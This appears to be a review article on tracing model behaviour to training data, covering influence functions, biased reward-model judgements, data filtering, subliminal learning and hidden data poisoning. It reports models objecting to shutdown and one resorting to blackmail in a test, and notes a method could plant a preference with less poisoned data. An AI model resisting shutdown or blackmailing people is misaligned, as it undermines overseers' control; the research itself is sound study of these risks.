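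Grosse and colleagues concluded that role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning. This is some reassurance that the model wasn't scheming to survive. But they warn that their scores probably don't capture larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, so the method could fail to detect an ability to plan that develops in that way. The scores also can't show whether fine-tuning encouraged the reply, because the team left fine-tuning out of the calculation.

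Imitation can be dangerous too. A model that controls a company's servers could harm the company by imitating Hal when someone tries to switch it off, whether or not the model planned anything.

The study also found that a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A story that described a computer's wish to live before mentioning a shutdown might therefore have an influence score close to zero.

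*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because changes in a model's parameters don't reliably correspond to changes in its behaviour. The studies of unwanted behaviour below mostly deal with fine-tuning, where it is practical to score the whole dataset and retrain the model.

### Which human judgements shape a reward model

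Developers often train chat models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a numerical reward. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that earn high rewards. If raters tend to choose longer answers whatever their quality, or answers that flatter the user, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery.

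When a rater prefers answer a to answer b, the reward model's loss on that judgement is

−log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r is the reward. Training on the judgement pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 1 − σ(r(a) − r(b)). If the model already gives the preferred answer 2 points more than the other, the strength is 0.12. If it gives the preferred answer 2 points less, the strength is 0.88. A judgement that contradicts what the model learned from the other raters therefore tends to have a large gradient. That makes unusual judgements stand out, but an unusual judgement could be a careless mistake or the only careful one.

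Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each training judgement raised or lowered the reward model's loss on a validation set, a small collection of judgements that the developer trusts. They then flag the training judgements that raised the loss most.

To test this, they took 15,000 judgements from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected. In one experiment they reversed 6.56% of the judgements to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour more flattering ones. The validation set for length contained 2,629 judgements in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. The one for flattery contained 171 in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. The reward model had 8 billion parameters.

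Influence scores ranked a reversed judgement above an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing. Other scoring methods, such as measuring how far a judgement was from those in the validation set, did so about 60% of the time. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores beat the language model GPT-4o by 5.3% on length and 14.8% on flattery.

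The researchers then applied the method to the original dataset, without reversing any judgements. People checked the 100 judgements that looked most harmful on the length test and another 100 chosen at random. They considered 47 of the flagged judgements wrong, compared with 13 of the random ones, so the method produces a useful shortlist for someone who will check each case. But they agreed with the original rater on 38 of the flagged judgements and called 15 a tie, so automatically reversing all 100 would correct 47 judgements and spoil 38.

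A validation set of as few as 50 judgements was enough, but it also had to resemble the training data. When the researchers took one from a different dataset, the success rate fell from 80% to 62%.

Min and colleagues also suggest that influence scores could help raters judge more like experts. They simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled only 432 pairs of answers, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both rated answers by a weighted sum of scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but with different weights. A program adjusted Bob's weights according to which of his judgements had helped or harmed the reward model's predictions of Alice's choices. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Real raters would be harder to correct, since they may also disagree about how correct or coherent an answer is, and are unlikely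 to change their habits by studying thousands of scores.

### Asking a language model to read the data

A developer could look for harmful training examples by asking a language model to read all the training data. Influence scores need to work better than this method to justify their extra complexity, at least when the harm is visible in the text.

Some evidence suggests that attribution methods can trace unsafe behaviour to training data. In one experiment, *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, removed the 30 training examples each method rated most unsafe and retrained the model. In one setting, removing the examples chosen by LESS, a gradient-based method, improved safety more than removing those chosen by Wildguard, a language model built to classify unsafe text.

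A long harmful reply can be a poor query because it may contain only a few harmful words. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) found that the signal from these words gets lost among the harmless ones. When replies are long, it recommends using a few training examples already known to be unsafe as the query instead, and searching for other training examples that make those more likely.

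Rosser and Lee report a less favourable comparison in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow type of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained on the rest.

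| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

The judge, a version of Google's Gemini, found nearly all the bad examples, which isn't surprising because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise. EK-FAC, the influence method, is supposed to find the examples that contribute most to the behaviour, yet removing the examples it chose reduced the behaviour only slightly more than removing random ones. It also used the most computation, taking about two hours on eight high-end processors. Kowal and colleagues had more success with similar datasets by scoring examples against a concept instead of particular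 replies, so some of EK-FAC's failure may come from using particular replies as the query.

Different instructions may help explain why the two comparisons with general language models seem to conflict. Rosser and Lee gave their judge a detailed description of the behaviour to look for, while Min and colleagues asked theirs only which of two answers was more helpful. A language model may share the raters' bias towards long or flattering answers, which would make it poor at detecting that bias in the data. An influence score instead measures a training example's effect on a validation set that people have chosen to be free of the bias. GPT-4o is also old by late 2026 standards, so a current model might do better.

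### Behaviours that survive the removal of their examples

Rosser and Lee then looked for the sources of broader behaviours in a version of Olmo 3. They fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common, including heavy use of bold type, a liberal lean and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest, and retrained the model. This generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did, whether the method used gradients, activations or a language model. The only clear exception was refusing harmful requests.

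Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like the phrase "your feelings are valid", so removing 10% of the data should have been enough to remove them all, but the model used the phrase as often as before. The researchers also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the model still used bold type in as many of its answers as before. When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared.

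The researchers' best guess is that the model had learned these habits earlier, as parts of the character of an AI assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's answers brought out the whole character. If so, it makes little sense to ask which fine-tuning examples taught the model to validate feelings. The researchers used a small sample of the data and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for a full training run.

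Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports a similar problem in the company's own Gemini 3 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model had some unwelcome traits that other models lacked. It often doubted that the year was 2026, and in a highly contrived test it resorted to blackmail. Filtering out fine-tuning examples that showed such traits worked surprisingly badly.

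The team tried swapping examples instead of removing them. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers from different models. Both traits persisted when the answers came from another Gemini model, but not when the team used Olmo's original training answers. The team then varied the answers to smaller groups of prompts:

- For the date confusion, what mattered was the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. If these had Gemini's answers and the rest had Olmo's, the trait appeared. If these had Olmo's answers and the rest had Gemini's, it didn't.
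- For blackmail, the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play had the same effect. The team thinks that the model learned a general readiness to play roles, which led to blackmail in the test.

When the team dropped either group of prompts, almost nothing changed. Without the date prompts, the model has no training examples about dates, so it follows what Gemini's other answers imply. Swapping in Olmo's answers instead teaches it something different about dates.

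Influence scores usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples, and Google DeepMind considers them poorly suited to cases where any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour. The team didn't need them to find the important groups. It guessed which prompts might matter, sorted them with a language model and retrained. Influence scores might still help researchers choose which groups to try.

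### Traits with no visible source

Sometimes training data passes on a trait that a reader could not find in the data. In subliminal learning, a student language model acquires a trait from a teacher model by training on data that the teacher produced but that is unrelated to the trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes teachers that favoured owls or were broadly misaligned, and that produced only sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers developed the same traits. According to a summary by the researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, this happens only when the teacher and student share the same base model.

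Developers often train a new model (the student) on the output of an older one (the teacher), so they could pass on a fault without seeing any sign of it in the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an explanation. Instructing the teacher to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. This slightly alters everything the teacher writes, and the student learns a similar vector by imitating that writing.

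Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the transfer depends mainly on the tokens, about 5% to 18% of the total, where teachers with different traits would have written different things. They also found that the transfer was fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly prevented it.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to continue lists of numbers, using continuations from an ordinary random number generator. They gave each number an influence score for how far it pushed the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists, but skipped the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. The original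 model named the elephant 17% of the time and the new one 80%. Skipping the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants instead reduced the figure to almost zero, and skipping random numbers left it near 17%.

Reading the top-ranked numbers would be pointless, because they have no meaning. But the scores did predict the direction of retraining's effect, so they were faithful in that respect even though the examples were irrelevant by ordinary standards.

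A rough calculation suggests that each number's effect could be very small. A rise from 17% to 80% multiplies the odds of naming an elephant by about 20. If the data contained 200,000 numbers, the researchers skipped 54,000 of them, so skipping each one had to raise the odds by only about 0.006% on average. Nobody could detect such an effect in a single number, but a program can score and sort all the numbers, then remove thousands that have small effects in the same direction.

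The numbers that worked also varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds, so a developer couldn't use one list of dangerous numbers to clean every dataset. Long and Paulo call their study preliminary and say they are unsure why the method works.

### GhostBusters and GradDiff

Real datasets are likely to show a behaviour more openly than random numbers do, but less openly than praise for elephants. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied such a case in *GhostBusters*, published on November 26, 2026. They argue that a language model can judge documents well when the behaviour is obvious in them, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

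The researchers used an existing test called Phantom Transfer. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI, a teacher model was instructed to like Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and then answered ordinary prompts. A filter removed answers that openly referred to the subject, but a student model trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. In the original Phantom Transfer study, even paraphrasing every answer didn't prevent this. The dataset has 4,000 of these poisoned answers, each paired with a clean answer to the same prompt.

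The researchers' GradDiff method is designed to identify the hidden preference when investigators don't know what to look for. In Barlark's account, its labels for the four datasets were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These don't name the preference exactly, since "US politics" is much broader than "likes Reagan", but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to test next. The British spelling also shows why reading a few top examples can fail even when the evidence is technically visible, since "colour" in one answer is only meaningful as part of a shift across 4,000 answers.

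A push too small to notice in one answer can be noticeable across many. Suppose each answer pushes the model towards the preference by 0.05 units on average, with random variation of 1 unit between answers. In a single answer, the push is only a twentieth of the variation. Across n independent answers, the total push grows in proportion to n but the random variation grows only in proportion to √n, so their ratio is 0.05√n. For 4,000 answers, the ratio is about 3.2, which is large enough to notice.

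The researchers also tried to remove the preference by replacing a few answers with their clean counterparts. They compared their new method, SwapMagic, with MAGIC, random choice, and a language model acting as judge. The table gives Barlark's figures for how often the student mentioned the subject. For the second column, the researchers started with poisoned data, which produced a rate of 63%. For the third, they started with clean data and swapped in poisoned answers.

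| Method of choosing answers | 1% of poisoned answers replaced with clean ones | 50% of clean answers replaced with poisoned ones |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random choice | 61% | 0% |

Replacing about 40 of the 4,000 answers halved the rate, and both methods that estimate the effect of training did much better than the judge. This is the opposite of Rosser and Lee's result with financial advice, where the harm was obvious. The third column also shows that someone could use SwapMagic to plant a preference with half as much poisoned data.

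However, the researchers consider Phantom Transfer an unrealistically easy test for estimating the effect of changes to the data. The methods were slow and expensive, and preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative. A developer also rarely has a clean counterpart for every suspicious answer. The study is good evidence that scores can help when reading the data fails, but it doesn't show that they would find a hidden trait in a commercial model.

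### Using attribution to steer pretraining

Matlin and colleagues argued in November 2026 that attribution should be judged by whether it helps developers choose pretraining data. Explaining a finished model cannot change how that model learned, but it might help developers improve the next one.

This use requires more than a list of past influences, because data that taught a model something may have nothing left to teach it. If ten documents have already taught a model when a bridge opened, an eleventh adds nothing. A proof in advanced algebra may be useless until the model has learned the basics and valuable afterwards. Matlin and colleagues write the value of a change a to the data as

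Δ(a | θ, w, B)

which is the change in some measure of the model's behaviour, given its current parameters θ, the current mixture of data w and the remaining training budget B. An influence score for a finished model doesn't estimate this.

They therefore want researchers to look for properties that influential documents share. A developer can check any new text for such a property, whereas a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from. Suppose the texts that most influenced the shutdown reply were mostly dialogues in which a machine bargains for its survival. The developer could train a small model with fewer of these dialogues and check whether it still objected to shutdown. The developer would also have to check the model's general language ability, related skills and other safety measures, because under this proposal an improvement in one can't make up for an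 unacceptable loss in another. If the test succeeded, the developer could filter out such dialogues using little compute, without calculating influence again.

Even a successful test could mislead. Removing the dialogues might work because of their style, or because they came from a website with other harmful content. Matlin and colleagues also warn against testing a change by unlearning alone, because behaviour that a model seems to have unlearned can return.

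They report no new experiments, but they say what would prove them wrong. Their position fails if filters based on attribution don't beat less computationally demanding ones on new text, given the same total computation, including that used to calculate influence. The less demanding filters might use a simple classifier or perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Even the experiment by Coalson and colleagues that greatly reduced toxicity hasn't passed this test, because its larger models trained on the same collection of text as the small one. Nobody has shown that the result carries over to new text or that the method beats a detector of toxic words that needs little computation.

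Simple judges and probes succeeded in Rosser and Lee's test, which suggests that attribution may often fail to meet this demanding standard. Matlin and colleagues expect attribution to be worth the effort when a broad category of data has opposing effects. For instance, some stories about AI might make a model more likely to resist shutdown, and others less likely. Filtering out all science fiction would remove both kinds, and a classifier that only recognised the genre couldn't tell them apart.

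### Where a value came from and whether it is good

Even if a developer traced the shutdown reply to a few hundred stories, this wouldn't show that it is bad for a model to prefer to keep running, just as tracing a model's honesty to a set of textbooks wouldn't show that honesty is good. Judging a belief only by where it came from is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy. A value has to be judged on other grounds, such as what happens when a model acts on it.

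Influence scores also can't determine whose values should count, because someone has to choose a standard before calculating them. Min and colleagues found raters' bias towards length by using a validation set that favoured short answers. With one that favoured long answers, the same formula would have flagged the raters who preferred short ones. Their expert, Alice, counted verbosity against an answer, but a student new to a subject may want the longer explanation. Alice was the expert only because the researchers gave her the weights that did best on a benchmark, and another benchmark could have produced a different expert.

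Matlin and colleagues argue that even if a text contributes a great deal to a model, this doesn't give a developer permission to train on it when its use is contested.

Developers can reply that they don't need influence scores to settle ethical questions. They have already decided that a chat model shouldn't flatter or blackmail people, and they need to know what to change. A list that is right about 47 judgements out of 100 is a real help to someone who would otherwise find 13. The answer-swapping experiments helped in the same way by showing Google DeepMind which answers to replace.

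The origin of a value can also give a reason to doubt it. If raters preferred long answers because they hadn't read them properly, their choices are poor evidence of what they value, so a developer has good reason to discount them. But if they read both answers carefully and still preferred the long one, calling their choice a bias means overruling them. Influence scores would look the same in both cases. A developer who publishes a list of biased judgements should therefore also publish the validation set, so that raters and the model's users can see what the developer counted as unbiased.
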